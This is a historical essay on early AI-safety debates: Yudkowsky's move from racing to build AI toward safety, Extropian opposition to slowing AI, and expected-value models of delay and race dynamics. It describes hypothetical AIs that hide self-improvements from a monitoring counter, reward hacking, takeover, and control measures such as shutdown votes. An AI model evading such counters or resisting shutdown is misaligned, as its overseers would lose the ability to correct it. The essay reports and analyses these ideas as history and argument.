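MacAskill and Assadi disagree with Bostrom more about whether survival should be the only priority. They imagine a world government that eliminates a 1 percent risk of extinction but permanently makes the future 5 percent worse by limiting freedom and diversity. Someone who only wants to avoid existential catastrophe would choose this government. But the expected value of the future is 99 percent of the best outcome without the government and 95 percent with it.

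A slowdown that requires permanent mass surveillance could do more harm than good for the same reason. Leitl had admitted that enforcing his ban would be oppressive, and even a total utilitarian should count this against the ban if the oppression might last. But *Beyond Existential Risk* lists international limits on AI among the ways to give people more time to think before they make irreversible decisions. A delay could therefore improve the future even if it did not make extinction less likely.

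### If the danger never ends

Bostrom's figure of ten million years also depends on the assumption that a civilization that colonizes the galaxies will last for billions of years. To have even a 1 percent chance of surviving a billion years at a constant level of risk, humanity would have to keep that risk below about one in two million per century. Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

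Thorstad examined what happens if the risk stays high in another paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023). In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. If *v* is the value of one century, the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. Reducing this century's risk to 19 percent is then worth a twentieth of a century, which justifies about five years of delay instead of ten million. Contrary to the usual view, high risk makes safety work less valuable here, because a civilization saved from one danger will probably die of another soon afterwards.

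Safety work is worth much more if the danger is temporary. Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls such a temporary period of danger the "time of perils". The next table gives the value Thorstad calculates for cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
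|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value is high only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that colonizing space would achieve this. Settlers on other planets would probably survive an asteroid that hit the Earth, but Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at one in ten thousand. Most of the danger comes from human technology. "A few stubborn Martian colonists" would hardly stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. People spread over many light years might have time to prepare for a danger from another star, but spreading that far would take many millennia.

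Colonization might still make safety valuable by making later centuries better. If a civilization expands in every direction at a constant speed, the space it occupies grows with the cube of time. If the value of each century grows in the same way, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth about 60 centuries like the present one, even if the risk stays at 20 percent in later centuries. Thorstad replies that the expansion would have to start soon, because at 20 percent a century humanity is unlikely to last long enough to benefit from a late start.

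Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom hoped. If it did, the period might be short and the later risk very low, as in the top right of the table. Making the first superintelligence safe would then be extremely important, even if this took decades longer. But the machine would have to remain friendly and in control for as long as the civilization lasted. If several rival superintelligences shared power instead, they might threaten one another for centuries, and a careful start would protect much less of the future than Bostrom supposed.

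## How the Singularity Institute moved from speed to safety, 1999 to 2004

When "Astronomical Waste" appeared in 2003, Yudkowsky already put safety ahead of speed, at least for the AI he meant to build himself. He had changed his mind because safety came to seem harder to him, not because of arguments about settling distant galaxies. In 1999 he thought a powerful AI would need little special care. By 2001 he thought it would need some, but that providing it would take little effort. By the end of 2002 he thought that nobody, including himself, knew how to provide it.

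### A plan that nobody could stop

The main problem in *The Plan to Singularity* was how to develop AI quickly. Yudkowsky wanted AI to grow as fast as the early Web had. Volunteers would write its core as open-source software, and companies would build an industry on top of it. They would start by selling tools that helped programmers find bugs. He also wanted to keep demand for new computers strong so that chips would keep improving, because the final program would need a supercomputer.

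He expected opposition and planned to get around it. If American law became too inconvenient, the project would move to Australia or, if necessary, China, and it would keep copies of its work in several countries in the meantime. Under a complete ban, the developers might go underground and submit encrypted code anonymously. He had already dropped the idea of running the AI on computers all over the internet, largely because it would give regulators and protesters an easy target. He thought it might be best if the Singularity could arrive without ever becoming a matter of public policy.

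Yudkowsky also worried about the institute's own board. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready to run and the board members, who had liked the idea in the abstract, lose their nerve. They might demand something like Asimov's laws, or stop all AI research and turn to uploading, as Leitl would have wished. Yudkowsky proposed letting the engineers leave with the code and start another institute. He wanted the person who understood the AI best to decide how to program it, and thought it a sufficient safeguard that such a person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal".

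Yudkowsky saw a board that might lose its nerve on the last day as a threat, because he expected nanotechnological war to kill everyone if AI came late. Such a board would be a useful safeguard if the AI were dangerous. But he wrote that humanity could not afford to be "picky" about the kind of Singularity it got, and he doubted that it mattered whether a mature mind had begun as a human baby or as an AI. His favorite fallback, in case nanotechnology came first, was a "brute-force" seed AI. Programmers would design it in advance and run it as soon as nanocomputers existed, and it would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities. A few years later, he listed brute force among the easy ways to wipe out humanity.

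### Goals as part of the work

By June 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky no longer expected an AI to develop good goals on its own. He wanted the AI to treat what its programmers said about right and wrong as evidence about its goal, not as the goal itself. It could then find and correct mistakes in what they had taught it, much as it would correct a wrong belief about chemistry. He saw no use in rules to restrain an AI with bad intentions, writing that once an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, its makers had already lost.

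The book also describes a brake on the AI's growth. A counter records how many improvements the AI has made to itself while no programmer was watching. In Yudkowsky's example, further growth is very desirable to the AI (+1,000 on an arbitrary scale) until the count reaches 50,000. It then becomes slightly undesirable (−100), so the AI stops pursuing it and calls the programmers. At 51,000 it becomes very undesirable (−10,000), and the AI suspends itself until they arrive. An AI that opposed the rule could hide improvements from the counter, but Yudkowsky hoped that an AI that understood the rule's purpose would look for uncounted improvements and report them.

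The 1999 strategy contains nothing of the kind, and in it he had wanted to stop people from interfering with the seed AI. But he was still in a hurry. He saw no good reason for a Friendly AI that had passed the human level not to "race at maximum speed" to superintelligence, because he thought the temptation to abuse power was a product of human evolution that an AI would not share. He also argued that waiting could not remove the danger, which humanity would face whether the first mind beyond the human level appeared tomorrow or in a million years.

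That may be true of some of the danger, but it doesn't settle how large the danger is. A team that has tested its methods for ten years will probably face less danger than one that starts tomorrow. Yudkowsky could overlook this because he expected the safety work to make up less than a tenth of the programming. He also expected skill at building AI to bring skill at making it safe. He thought anyone who could build an AI that ran on a Pentium III, an ordinary desktop chip of the time, was "vastly smarter" than he was, and he hoped that person would also know far more about Friendliness.

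### Late 2002

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated the end of this confidence to late 2002, when he asked what the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have done if somebody had built it. He concluded that it would have killed everyone, to the extent that his barely coherent proposals described a machine at all.

Yudkowsky wrote this six years afterwards, when he had good reason to want a clean break with his younger self, but an earlier text supports part of the story. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled making a huge philosophical mistake at sixteen that led him to think he only had to create a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not admit that there was a problem until he was twenty (he turned twenty in September 1999). That admission explains why he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*. His estimate of his own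 chances changed in 2002. He had already accepted that somebody had to design the AI's goals, but according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he had never really believed that he could fail, any more than a teenager who refuses to wear a seat belt believes in car accidents.

He stopped relying on good intentions because a machine acts on what its designers built, whatever they hoped for. The 2004 essay gives two examples in which the designers mean well. An AI that is rewarded whenever a pleased user presses a button may end up filling the solar system with ever larger numbers that represent its total reward. An AI trained to make people smile may fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces instead. Hibbard had proposed something close to the second design as a legal requirement.

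Competence did not guarantee safety either, because taking the lead requires different skills from making an AI safe. Yudkowsky now divided the safety problem into three tasks: keeping a goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself, choosing a good goal, and finding a way to specify goals that does not automatically kill everyone. He thought the last was by far the hardest. But a project can produce a self-improving AI without solving any of them, by trying parts until some work together, evolving programs, or simply using more computing power.

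This undid his main argument against regulation in 2001, which relied on the brightest researchers being ahead and taking care. By 2004 these were the people he feared most. When someone asked what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI, he answered that terrorists were a less urgent worry than "brilliant young well-intentioned" people at universities with plenty of investors' money. He expected the same result from either group, but thought the researchers were far more likely to build an AI first.

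In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not been "graded on a curve", meaning that even the best project in the world could kill everyone if the problem was too hard for it.

He concluded that he should have refused to go ahead until he knew the ground was safe. He wrote that there are many clever arguments for stepping on ground that might contain a landmine, and that they all sound less clever after the explosion. Taken literally, this rule would forbid any AI forever, since nobody can be certain that a new kind of machine is safe. He had rejected this kind of rule in April 2001, when he told Leitl that nobody can avoid every risk of extinction and that people should choose the smallest. In 2004 he worked by a more practical rule, which was not to trust any part of the system until he had seen that it worked better than he did.

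Holding back was also embarrassing. Other researchers and the public respected people who were writing code, or who at least said they would start as soon as somebody paid them. A person who said "I'm not ready" looked no different from the billions of people who did not know how to build an AI. Yudkowsky thought that wanting to be able to say he was ready had delayed the change by years.

### A good word for smarter people

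In a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader quoted in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research organizations pursue human intelligence enhancement. He offered to hand over all his ideas on the subject if somebody would provide at least a hundred million dollars a year and solve the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical products. He explained that the Singularity Institute worked on AI because people were not paying enough attention to support enhancement research, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking" (the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles regularly).

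The reader could not tell whether Yudkowsky had written this before or after he changed his mind. He had already raised the idea in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he estimated that, at the rate of progress at the time, people whose brains had been modified in childhood would begin to contribute around 2030, ten years later than AI. He also suggested letting people watch their own brain activity on a scanner while they reasoned, so that they might learn to notice when they were making excuses.

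Enhancing human intelligence has an advantage over simply delaying AI. If nobody is clever enough to make AI safe, more time for the same people may not be enough, but cleverer people might solve the problem. However, they would have to arrive before the AI did, and by Yudkowsky's own dates they would be late. Leitl had faced the same difficulty with uploading six months earlier and concluded that somebody must hold AI back in the meantime. Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion in this message, but he and Soares now do. They want a treaty against superintelligence and think that genetically engineered geniuses might help to prepare for it.

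### Why losing the race stopped mattering

AI researchers often answered talk of safety by saying that if they slowed down, someone who cared less would win. Yudkowsky admitted in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he used to say such things too. He came to think the argument persuaded people because they could easily picture newspapers reporting a rival's success but could not picture their own mistake leading to six billion deaths.

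This explains why people might overrate the argument, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. Suppose that a project can launch an unprepared AI now, which has a chance *u* of being safe. If it waits and prepares, that chance rises to *s*, but there is a chance *L* that a rival launches first with an AI whose chance of being safe is *r*. Waiting then gives an overall chance of

(1 − *L*) × *s* + *L* × *r*,

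and launching at once is better only if

*L* > (*s* − *u*)/(*s* − *r*).

The table uses invented numbers. Preparation raises the chance of a safe AI to 80 percent, and the rival's AI has a 10 percent chance of being safe.

| Chance that the project's unprepared AI is safe | Chance of losing the race above which it should launch at once |
|---|---|
| 60% | 29% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 15% | 93% |
| 10% | Never |

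In 2001 Yudkowsky's beliefs put him near the top of this table. He thought his own project was much safer than its rivals even if it rushed, so losing the race to one of them would be a disaster. After 2002 he thought an unprepared AI would kill everyone no matter who built it, which puts him in the bottom row. In that row the chance of losing doesn't affect the decision, because a rival's win would be no worse than the result of rushing.

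Vladimir Nesov, a reader of the essay, wrote that outrunning other dangers only becomes relevant when you can offer a better outcome. Carl Shulman, who also wrote about extinction risks, was more careful. He thought it could be right to cut back on precautions because a rival was even more reckless, as in the middle rows, but that people go wrong when they use the argument in a biased way. A developer could easily believe that his own unprepared AI has a 60 percent chance of going well rather than 15 percent, and no test exists to correct him.

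### Learning by building

Ben Goertzel was much closer to having a program to run. On 30 April 2001 he told fellow enthusiasts that 15 to 30 people could turn the current Webmind engine into a real AI in one to three years. That is 15 to 90 person-years of work, well within a software company's budget. He hoped to release a more solid version late in 2001 so that others could add to it. A correspondent had suggested that a seed AI should at first deal only with software, including its own. Goertzel did not think the system itself was a rich enough environment to learn from, but "fortunately, we have the Net".

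Nobody finished a real AI on that schedule, but Goertzel's view of safety does not depend on it. He thought developers would learn to make AI safe mainly by building early systems, well below the human level, and seeing how they behaved and responded to teaching. On this view, Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to make AI safe before there were any such systems to observe.

Shane Legg, who had worked with Goertzel at Webmind and later co-founded DeepMind, argued along the same lines in 2008, in the discussion under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He understood Yudkowsky to want a very robust solution to Friendliness before anyone built a powerful AI. He thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that waited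 for a solution would not be first.

Yudkowsky answered that the two could not be separated. He wrote that doing the right thing "is the AI", rather than a module that programmers could add to a finished one. Work on Friendly AI was work on general AI with large parts of the possible designs ruled out as unstable. He said that he had already solved a few basic problems, and that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. To see what the problem required, he argued, a person had to forget completely about rivals and time pressure.

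Legg replied that this made matters worse. He argued that the institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, so its work was unlikely to affect the future. Another reader answered that in that case "we're all doomed". Goertzel added that studying a problem before you know enough to build anything was already called theoretical AI research, and that a good part of the academic field did it.

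Legg was right about the race, and he and Goertzel were largely right about method. The deep-learning systems that became powerful have little in common with the designs Yudkowsky was trying to make safe. Researchers have learned a great deal about deception and other failures by studying real models, which is why Amodei thought by 2026 that a slowdown had become worthwhile. But neither man dwelt on the method's main drawback in these exchanges. People who build AI to learn how to make it safe also bring dangerous AI closer, and they may build it faster than they learn to make it safe.

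### Hard and soft takeoff in 2003

Developers can learn from early systems only if those systems stay weak for long enough. On SL4 in May 2003, Goertzel traced the quarrel over regulation to disagreement about how fast AI would take off. In the message that Hibbard quoted, he wrote that people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely imagined one radical insight into AI design, followed by a single system repeatedly improving itself. He thought much of the institute's writing was more relevant to that scenario.

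Hibbard expected a long warning, partly because higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones. He doubted that anyone could hide an intelligent machine for long in an open society like the United States, because it has many whistleblowers. He also found it hard to imagine a safe Singularity created in secret. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had called for creating the Singularity without the public noticing, if possible.

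In a soft takeoff, a developer sees small failures before large ones and can correct them. In a hard takeoff, the developer may test a harmless, unintelligent system and have a superintelligence two days later, with no guarantee that anything that worked on the first will work on the second. Goertzel's own forecast of a "semi-hard" takeoff fits badly with his confidence in learning by experiment, since it would leave him little time to learn. Yudkowsky's rule from 2001 was to design for a hard takeoff even if a soft one was more likely. That is sensible when the preparation takes little time and effort. Once he believed that it might take many years, a project that followed the rule would be overtaken by projects that assumed a soft takeoff.

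AI has improved over years, as Hibbard expected, and researchers have had time to study weaker systems. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 feared that this would end once AI took over the research.

### The deadline in 2004

Yudkowsky thought he had no time to spare. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he wrote that the Earth was due to vanish in a puff of tiny smiling faces, with "an unknown deadline and Moore's Law ticking". He had wanted to protect Moore's Law in 1999, but now he wrote that more computing power steadily reduced the brilliance needed to wipe out humanity and did not help at all with Friendly AI. The institute had to find money and people, solve the technical problems, and start its AI before anyone else "throws something together" that could do nothing except improve itself.

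He worried that speculation about the world his proposal might produce would waste time, so he required members of SL4 to give money to the institute before they could take part in it: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the Singularity. Members could still point out problems without paying.

The proposal was about what a Friendly AI should do first. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. If the wishes were too confused to predict, the AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

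Yudkowsky would not let the programmers steer the result, because that would amount to taking over the world, but he would let them stop it. They might vote to shut the AI down, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. If the first attempt failed, he would allow them perhaps three tries in all, because he thought a team that needed more was too incompetent to continue. Five years earlier he had designed an institute whose board could not halt the final AI, but he now regarded halting it as a right that nobody could take away from its programmers.

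Yudkowsky wrote that if they said no, humanity would be "no worse off than before". That is true only if the lost time doesn't matter. A team that shuts down its AI and starts again may lose years, and one of the many "dabblers" he complained about could finish in that time. He was willing to accept that risk, which shows how far he had moved since 1999.

He did want the world to slow down, but only after somebody had built a superintelligence and gotten it right. He hoped the AI would then give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and his one piece of advice for life after the Singularity was to take it slowly.

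### Brakes for one project

The institute was now willing to delay its own AI, but it did not ask anyone to slow the whole field. In May 2003 Hibbard listed the institute and most members of SL4 among those who wanted to allow AI without regulation. Yudkowsky had given his reasons in 2001, and some were still good. Governments might choose a foolish theory of safety, careful projects might stop before careless ones, and a tiny organization had little hope of persuading anybody.

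Other reasons had disappeared. He no longer believed that safety was a small part of the work, that the brightest researchers would take care of it, or that the danger was around 20 percent. With the figures he gave Leitl in April 2001, a slowdown needed a two in three chance of success to be worth trying, and with those in *Creating Friendly AI* it needed 78 percent. If going ahead carries a 90 percent risk and a failed slowdown raises it to 95, a slowdown that would remove all risk needs only about a 5 percent chance of success (1 − 90/95). If success would only reduce the risk to 50 percent, it needs about 11. Someone might reasonably have thought even that was too high in 2004, when hardly anyone outside the lists had heard of the problem. But the case against a slowdown was much weaker than it had been in 2001, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* does not reconsider it when discussing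 the deadline.

The race formula supports the same conclusion. Suppose a careful project has a 90 percent chance of losing, with the other numbers as in the table. If it waits and prepares, the overall chance of a safe AI is 17 percent. If something slowed its rivals enough to halve its chance of losing, that overall chance would rise to about 49 percent. Once a project has decided not to rush, few things help it more than a slowdown of its rivals, unless the slowdown mainly stops careful projects.

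In June 2002 Yudkowsky had asked Leitl what would end the period of danger, and Leitl had given only a vague reply. By 2004 Yudkowsky could also have given a better answer himself, which was that finishing the theory of Friendly AI would end it. He wanted time for that work, and it was the kind of work that would make a slowdown worthwhile.

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky now says that he spent several years as an "accelerationist", hoping to create AI as quickly as possible, before he recognized that alignment "didn't come free". Alignment is the current word for giving an AI the goals its makers intend. His description fits the views he expressed in *The Plan to Singularity*. It fits his views in 2001 less well, because by then he knew that Friendliness would take work, though he underestimated how much, and he still wanted to hurry.

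Years after the institute turned from speed to safety, its website still had a sentence saying that the institute existed to accelerate the Singularity and so hasten the benefits for humanity. When somebody wrote to ask about this, the institute replied that the sentence was out of date.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, made a broader criticism in 2025. He wrote that the early AI safety researchers had clearly erred in neglecting, or at least not stressing, the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause. Some of them had since come to favor a pause, but he thought they were partly responsible when others repeated their mistake, because they had not publicly examined it. He feared that a new group would form around problems such as the welfare of AI systems, the concentration of power and AI-driven persuasion. If its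 members built their careers on having solutions, they would find it hard to admit later that the work needed decades.

Yudkowsky did consider a slowdown, and argued against it at length in 2001 and 2002. Dai's criticism is stronger for the years that followed, when Yudkowsky had given up the assumptions behind those arguments but kept the conclusion. Yudkowsky has been unusually open about his past, but his confessions in the 2008 essay and the book's supplement cover only his haste to build an AI, not the fact that he also told other people not to try to slow one down.

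Some people who answered Dai doubted that a pause had ever been possible. One had believed since the early 1990s that no usefully long pause could happen, and had only become more pessimistic about finding solutions without one. Another recalled an even earlier idea, that people had to hurry to build a friendly AI and use it to prevent hostile ones. This commenter thought that some heads of AI companies probably still believed this, and that the belief was helping to drive the race.

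## Why most of the movement opposed a slowdown

Yudkowsky kept opposing a slowdown after giving up several of his reasons, so the arguments alone may not explain what people on the lists believed. Many of them also had political principles, opponents and personal hopes that made a slowdown unattractive, though this doesn't show that their opinion was wrong.

### The balance of opinion

In May 2003, Hibbard wrote in passing that "most members" of SL4 wanted to allow AI without regulation. This is the most direct statement about the balance of opinion, but it is weak evidence. He was arguing against these people at the time, he gave no count, and someone who rejects regulation might still want developers to slow down voluntarily. SL4 also attracted people who already wanted a Singularity.

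Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, used a poll from February and March 2002 to describe the membership of the Extropians list. More than 80 percent of respondents were men, and more than half were under 30. About 56 percent called themselves libertarians or supporters of "anarchist/self-governance". On average, respondents expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017. Hughes reported no question about slowing AI. Libertarians would probably have disliked a government ban, but some may have thought AI dangerous enough to justify an exception.

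Hughes also wrote that list members generally "waved off" catastrophic risks as easy to fix or worth taking. He belonged to a rival, more left-wing branch of transhumanism, and the remark is too sweeping. Leitl and Sandberg had discussed in detail how an AI might kill everyone, and some members who opposed a slowdown took the danger seriously. In June 2002 Ames called Leitl's warning that a successful experiment would very probably blight the Earth "quite correct", but added that the result would depend on how people built the AI and that he was not going to stop trying. Smigrodzki preferred Leitl's plan to Yudkowsky's and gave it up only because he thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out. He saw building a Friendly AI as an "escape forward".

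### Progress and liberty

Max More's *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998), the Extropians' written creed, listed seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. More wanted to "sustain and quicken" the evolution of intelligence. He rejected coercion, even for the "good of the whole", and central control by "self-proclaimed experts". A ban on AI would force developers to stop for everyone's good, and experts would have to decide which projects were too dangerous, so anyone who took these principles seriously would be suspicious of a ban from the start.

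Ben Goertzel, who knew several leading Extropians, thought they wanted to push ahead with every technology as fast as possible. But *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) also called the movement "certainly not an orthodoxy", and Goertzel's summary makes More sound less cautious than he was. More favored "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", although two sentences later he favored "surging ahead". In the 1995 version of his principles, he attacked environmentalists for imagining catastrophes. By 1998 he had removed the attack and replaced a principle that praised the free market with one that accepted many kinds of open society.

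More's case for liberty was mainly about people who experiment on themselves. He wanted them to judge the risks and accept the consequences. A seed AI would endanger people who had not agreed to the experiment, and many libertarians accept using force against someone who endangers others. More also warned that changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. He was thinking of social planning, but the warning applies at least as well to building a superintelligence.

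Some members had personal reasons to distrust authority. Yudkowsky told Goertzel that well-meaning adults had harmed him as a child because they did not understand him, and that this was one source of his libertarianism. He later made similar objections to review boards and Congress, which he expected to impose foolish safety rules with good intentions. The connection is plausible, but Goertzel did not claim that Yudkowsky's childhood explained his views on regulating AI.

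### The Proactionary Principle

In 2004, after an online conference that the Extropy Institute held in February, More gave the fullest account of his approach to risk. He wanted to replace the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, a well-known version of the principle, calls for precautions against a threatened harm even before science has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Other versions cover only serious or irreversible harm, and the Rio Declaration of 1992 adds that the precautions should be cost-effective.

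Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

| Issue | Precautionary principle | Proactionary Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Who must make the case | People who want to go ahead | People who want restrictions |
| Harm that science has not established | Can justify restrictions | Ranks below known and proven harm |
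| Benefits lost through restrictions | Only some versions consider costs | Decision-makers must estimate them |
| Technology with good and bad effects | Often prohibition, according to More | Usually compensation or repair |

More asked decision-makers to rely on science instead of popular fears, and to treat natural and technological risks alike. He wanted them to consider restrictions only when harm is both severe and reasonably likely, to allow for people's ability to adapt, and to keep any restriction in proportion to the harm. He ranked threats to human life above threats to the environment, immediate threats above distant ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and irreversible threats above temporary ones.

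He objected mainly that people who apply the precautionary principle imagine the worst result of a new technology and assume that doing without it is harmless. If earlier generations had followed the principle, he argued, there would have been no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. This objection is strong against a rule that demands proof of complete safety, but weaker against the Rio version, which says only that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures.

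More's ranking does not settle AI's priority. In 2004 a hostile superintelligence was a distant and uncertain threat, which lowers its priority, but it was also deadly and irreversible, which raises it. More wanted the measure with the highest expected value. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 20 percent could use that test to defend even a delay with very large drawbacks, while someone who put it at one in a billion could not. When nobody has good evidence, the result depends largely on who has the burden of proof, which More had placed on people like Leitl.

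More also valued "learning by acting". If a pesticide turns out to be harmful, a government can withdraw it and a company can compensate the victims, but nobody can do either after an AI has killed everyone. In the same year, Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite approach and refused to trust any part of his own design that he had not seen work.

The Proactionary Principle is good evidence of how More and his allies had been thinking, though it came too late to explain why people opposed a slowdown in 2000 or 2002. Before it appeared, More had already demanded that Joy count the lives lost through relinquishment.

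### The opponents of human enhancement

The Extropians were also fighting people who wanted to restrict biotechnology. President George W. Bush appointed Leon Kass, a conservative bioethicist, to chair his Council on Bioethics. Its members included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who attacked human genetic engineering in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). According to a hostile history from IEET, a transhumanist think tank, the council recommended a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and then turned to the dangers of human enhancement in the report *Beyond Therapy*. The Extropy Institute (2004) called the report "ultraconservative" and organized its February conference to answer it.

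The movement feared such opponents before Kass's council existed. In 2001, shortly before Bush chose Kass, Natasha Vita-More announced a political group, the Progress Action Coalition, or "Pro-Act". A news report that Hughes quotes described its opponents as "neo-Luddites" hostile to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. They included Bill Joy, Greenpeace and the biotechnology critic Jeremy Rifkin. A Pro-Act supporter might therefore have thought that anyone who wanted to slow AI was siding with people who wanted to ban cloning and genetically modified crops.

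Neither Vita-More nor Hughes shows that the Extropians opposed limits on AI for fear of strengthening Kass and Fukuyama. Vita-More's list shows only that she grouped these disputes together, and Hughes quotes nobody who made the argument about AI. The fear would have been reasonable, since a law against one technology can serve as a model for the next.

The reason Extropians distrusted requests for safety is better documented. In *ENTROPIAN ALERT! Another warning for us to organize*, More (2001) forwarded a report by Ronald Bailey of the libertarian magazine *Reason* on a meeting of technology's critics in New York, for which about 1,400 people had registered. Bailey asked Martin Teitel, who directed a group opposed to biotechnology, how a scientist could prove a crop safe without the field trials that the precautionary principle would forbid. Teitel replied that this was the point, and that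 it was politically easier to ask for safety than to say he wanted to shut the science down.

Bailey was openly contemptuous of the meeting, but if he quoted Teitel correctly, his readers had good reason to wonder whether "wait until it is safe" meant "never". Leitl did not deserve that suspicion, because he wanted a delay so that people could become more than human, an outcome Kass and Fukuyama hoped to prevent.

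### Living long enough to benefit

More put an indefinite lifespan in the first of his principles, and many Extropians had signed up to be frozen in the hope of getting one. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Hibbert, Eder and colleagues) includes an answer in which one member called being frozen the second-worst thing that can happen to a person, after dying without being frozen. Another answer gave 2035 as the most common guess for the Singularity, soon enough for most Extropians to hope to see it.

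Opponents of a slowdown often argued that delay would cause deaths. In 2004 *The Proactionary Principle*, on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, blamed relinquishment for "millions of avoidable deaths", meaning deaths that medical research could prevent. Max More applied the point to AGI in his January 2026 debate with Yudkowsky. According to Mindplex, he argued that everyone alive is dying of aging and that AGI could help.

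The Extropians' ages weaken the inference, easy for critics to make, that they wanted AI quickly to save themselves. Someone who was 29 in 2002 would be 44 in 2017, the average date in the poll, and 64 after a further delay of twenty years. Most people live longer than that. A short delay threatened members' parents and the older members much more than the young men who made up most of the list. Self-interest explains their hostility to a permanent ban better than their hostility to a ten-year delay. It could also be a reason to favor delay, as it was for den Otter, who hoped to postpone the Singularity because he wanted to live indefinitely.

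Cryonics may have influenced how the movement thought about risk. Ralph Merkle, who had debated Joy at Stanford, popularized a table of four outcomes. People who sign up live if cryonics works and die if it doesn't, while those who don't sign up die either way, so signing up can only help, apart from the cost. Robert Munafo, who maintains the collection of answers, noted in 2010 that this resembles Pascal's wager, the comparison More had used against Joy. Someone who is certain to die might gamble on AI in the same way, but an AI that fails could also kill people who would otherwise have lived for decades.

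### Was the Singularity inevitable?

People who think a technology is inevitable have little reason to campaign against it. Kurzweil encouraged this attitude by treating the arrival of intelligent machines as the continuation of a trend. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (15 June 2002), Yudkowsky complained that this left no room for anyone to affect the outcome. He thought Kurzweil wanted to win the argument that the Singularity was coming, and so resisted every suggestion that some action would make a good one more likely. In his view, accepting such a suggestion would mean admitting that without the action the Singularity might go wrong or never happen.

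Yudkowsky gave two examples of where this led. Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI in 2029, but thought people would still understand events for another eleven years. When Yudkowsky asked why AIs thinking a million times as fast as people would not speed up technology, Kurzweil replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's Law to stay on course. In Yudkowsky's view, Kurzweil was describing ordinary industrial progress, with superintelligence as one of its products. Minds that much faster would surely change the pace of research, so Yudkowsky's criticism of the forecast was fair, but his account of Kurzweil's motives was a guess.

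Yudkowsky wanted Kurzweil to send students into relevant professions or fund research, not to call for a slowdown. But if a few people can bring the Singularity forward, others can presumably delay it, and that same week he had been telling Leitl that nobody could. He could defend both positions by saying that a ban fails as soon as one project succeeds, but that doesn't show that AI will arrive on the same date whatever people do.

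More did not teach that progress was inevitable either. He wrote that practical optimism and passive faith were "incompatible". Humanity+'s later statement, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, says that progress is possible and desirable but not inevitable. Hughes nevertheless compared the Singularity to the Second Coming, because believers did not have to organize to bring either about. He also noticed that the Extropians had founded Pro-Act, a political group to defend technology, despite this faith. They would not have needed one if nothing could stop technology.

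Most of them probably held the less extreme view that governments could delay a technology or drive it abroad but not prevent it everywhere. This view is still common among their successors. In October 2025, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* dismissed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which more than 30,000 people had signed, as a futile attempt to "halt the march of technological progress".

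### Risk in the Transhumanist Declaration

The World Transhumanist Association tried to write a statement that transhumanists of all political views could sign. Bostrom circulated a draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, in March 1998. *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* argued that people were more likely to benefit from new technology if they were open to it than if they tried to ban it. It said it would be tragic if people lost enormous benefits through "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", or if intelligent life went extinct through "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies".

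This favors openness but does not rule out a slowdown, since a supporter could argue that a ban on self-improving AI was necessary. Leitl and den Otter both commented on the draft, and *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) lists both men among its original authors.

The text that Hughes reprinted in March 2002 is almost the same on this point. The drafters had dropped the word "enormous" from their description of the benefits but left the sentence about extinction unchanged. They had replaced their call for "serious effort" with one for "systematic research" into the long-term consequences of technology, and had added the well-being of "artificial intellects" to their aims. After two years of argument following Joy's essay, they still did not name AI as a possible cause of extinction.

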